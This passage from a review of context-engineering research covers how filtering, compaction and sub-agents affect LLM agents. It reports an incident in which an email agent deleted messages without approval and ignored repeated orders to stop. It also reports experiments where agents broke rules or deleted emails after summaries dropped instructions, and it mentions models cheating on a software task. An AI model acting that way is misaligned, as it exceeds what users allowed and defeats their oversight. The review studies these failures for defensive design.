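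Whether filtering context helps depends mostly on how often inputs contain red herrings. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of needed facts, and each question depends on one of them. The filter then drops the needed fact for 10% of questions. That loss is acceptable if every input contains a red herring, but too high if only one in ten does. Researchers who test filters on inputs full of red herrings may therefore recommend one that would make an ordinary system worse. This calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, although a missed allergy can matter much more than a wrong exam answer.

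### Notes that collapse into a summary

Repeated summarizing can destroy information suddenly. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that kept notes on what it learned from a series of tasks with everyday apps. After each task, a model rewrote the whole set of notes. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

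"Agentic Context Engineering" uses the term "context collapse" for the loss of accumulated notes when a model rewrites them all at once. The evidence is a single case, which shows that such a loss can happen but not how often. The paper's remedy is to store the notes as separate entries that software can add, update or remove one at a time, so that no single rewrite can erase everything. The paper also argues that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed contexts and can decide for themselves what is relevant.

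The notes were lessons from similar tasks, so most of them were probably useful, and this result need not conflict with the evidence that irrelevant text harms models. It suggests that length is a poor guide to what to cut.

### Task scores after compaction

Cutting an agent's history can work very well. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, charge by charge, until the remaining balance was zero. Each action returned a long description of the form on the screen.

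| What the agent kept | Bills completed | Tokens for 50 bills | Hours for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,480,996 | 14.6 |
| Last five actions and their results | 79.0% | 535,274 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus a short summary of earlier actions | 91.6% | 553,374 | 5.8 |

Deleting old results added 8 points, and putting back a short summary of some of them added another 12.6, so the agent had needed a little of the deleted material. Old screens are also unusually safe to delete, because a newer screen shows the current state of the form. The method did not delete the user's messages, so the list of charges stayed in context. The Microsoft team presents the study as evidence about this kind of office work rather than about agents in general.

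Compaction also takes time. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) tested their own company's compaction product. It raised the share of long coding tasks that a model with a small context window solved from 41% to 53%. The gain vanished when each session was limited to 45 minutes, because a typical summary took 161 seconds to write.

Stronger models with larger windows seem less sensitive to how early compaction begins. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of compaction on long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. However, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at reproducing research papers with later compaction and 0.38 with the earliest.

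No method beat asking the model to summarize its own work, and some did worse, but only for certain models. Deleting the written reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not clearly change Claude Opus 4.6's score. The tests covered few tasks, with two runs of each, so they could have missed modest losses.

Salle and colleagues also doubt that these tasks are representative. The goal never changes, and the agent saves its progress in files, so it can reread most of what a summary omits. They contrast this with earlier results in which a GPT-5 agent using compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test but 0.1 on a test whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

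### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. This had worked in a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that Willison reproduces.

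Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts rely on Yue's own report. The lost instruction can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it carried on after Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this case. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until told to. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

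The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 (37%) of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summaries may have contributed to deletions in other ways than by omitting the instruction. One described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

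The sessions before and after compaction involved different requests, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the same forbidden request with and without compaction. One rule banned emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule with the full history in context, but they did in 30% of sessions after compaction.

For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary directly. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never after Chen added it back to the same summary. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations. But the full history in that comparison had only 5,900 tokens, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow a rule in a 500,000-token history.

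Chen's summaries were also very short. Raising their limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%. Most of the harm involved rules that a model could know only from its context, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as refusing to reveal secret keys. Rules in the system message, the standing instructions that the software preserves through compaction, were unaffected.

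Estimates of how many rules survive vary widely, partly because the tests differ so much.

| Test | Material | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 user instructions from 44 programming sessions | 81% in the next summary |
| Salle and colleagues, software task | Three rules against cheating | About 69% after one summary, 36% after ten and 12% after thirty |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 sets of agent instructions, with the text halved each time | 53% after one summary, 10% after five |
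| Wang and colleagues | One rule added to a long history | 17% on average |

Wang and colleagues' figure is probably low for ordinary use, because they built many of their histories by joining separate conversations and usually stated the rule only once, at the beginning. But even in the real sessions, where the figure was 81%, summaries lost 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of instructions about what to build. An agent can often infer what to build from its unfinished work, but there may be nothing in the files to show that the user told it not to touch something.

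Losing a rule doesn't always cause bad behavior. In the software task, the models that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have caused them to start. The loss also won't show up in task scores, because an agent can do the task well while breaking a rule.

A developer can avoid much of this by storing rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a separate list and attach the list to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules. On questions with two options, it raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

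Such a list still depends on recognizing which statements are rules. When Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote safety rules as plain statements of fact, like the one about penicillin, GPT-5.4-mini recognized only 62% of them as rules. Asking whether removing the statement could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%.

Tool-result clearing is a lighter alternative to summarizing the conversation. It deletes old tool results, such as the contents of a file, but keeps the user's messages and a record of each action. The agent can read the file again if it needs to. This suits agents whose context consists mostly of bulky results, but it can't shorten a conversation that is long because of its messages.

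### What a sub-agent doesn't know

A sub-agent starts with an empty context, so the main agent's earlier errors and digressions can't distract it. Anthropic says a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part of a task and then return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The company reports a substantial improvement over single agents on complex research, which often divides into separate searches.

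The main agent may pass on a task without the rules that apply to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested a similar problem by dividing 200 sets of agent instructions into parts. When they divided the sets by length, 93% had at least one part that was missing a rule that applied to it. Dividing by topic reduced this to 40%. Copying each rule into every part it applied to eliminated the problem but lengthened the text by 14.5% on average. They did not run sub-agents, so these figures don't measure how often a main agent leaves out a rule.

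The main agent also has to rely on the sub-agent's report. If the sub-agent leaves out a detail because it seemed irrelevant to its own part of the task, the main agent may never learn about it.

### Useless details that weaken a stereotype

Removing useless details may also strengthen stereotypes in judgments about people. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, describe another part of the 1981 research by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. Participants expected an engineering student to tolerate stronger electric shocks than a music student. A useless personal detail, such as that the student was Catholic, narrowed the gap. Dilution weakened the stereotype here, so an editor who deleted the detail but left the word "engineering" might strengthen it again.

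In three studies from 1989, Hilton and Fein found that clearly irrelevant details, such as buying a notebook before class, had little effect on stereotypes. Stereotypes weakened when the details were of a kind that usually helps people judge someone, such as how the person gets on with their parents, even though they didn't help with the judgment at hand.

They found the same pattern in a 1992 experiment in which Democrats and Republicans considered a political candidate. Details that seemed informative made participants rely less on their opinion of the candidate's party. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since a party label is good evidence of what a politician will do.

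The dilution effect isn't universal. Fein and Hilton cite a 1984 study by Heilman as an exception, and Peters and Rothbart's results suggest that a detail that fits the stereotype could strengthen it. If a task doesn't require the group label, removing both the label and the details is safer than removing only the details. All of this evidence comes from people. A developer could test a model by comparing its judgments of files with both the label and the details, files with only the label, and files with neither.

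### When limiting context is a control, a trade-off or both

Limiting context is a safeguard when it prevents a specific harm, software outside the model enforces the limit, and the task doesn't need the missing material. One example is a booking assistant that sees only a user's free times, which are all it needs to find an open hour.

Limiting context is a trade-off when the aim is a better or cheaper answer and any cut might remove something useful. This applies to retrieval filters, most compaction, and the changes to attention heads that blocked helpful text along with irrelevant text. A developer has to measure the gain and the loss on realistic inputs, because the frequency of red herrings alone can move the break-even point from 31% to 3%.

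Limiting context can both help and harm when the same material is useful and risky. For example, deleting a patient's message protects later steps from any instruction hidden in it, but may also remove a mention of an allergy and lead to the wrong prescription. Replacing the message with fixed fields avoids this only if the form's designer thinks to include allergies.

Compaction needs particular care because a developer who adopts it only to save space may accidentally remove a safety rule. If the rule exists only in the conversation, the developer should store it separately, restore it after every summary and give it to each sub-agent whose work it governs. Deletions continued even after Wang and colleagues restated the instruction, which is a reason to enforce the most important rules outside the model too, for example by having the email program refuse any deletion the user hasn't approved.
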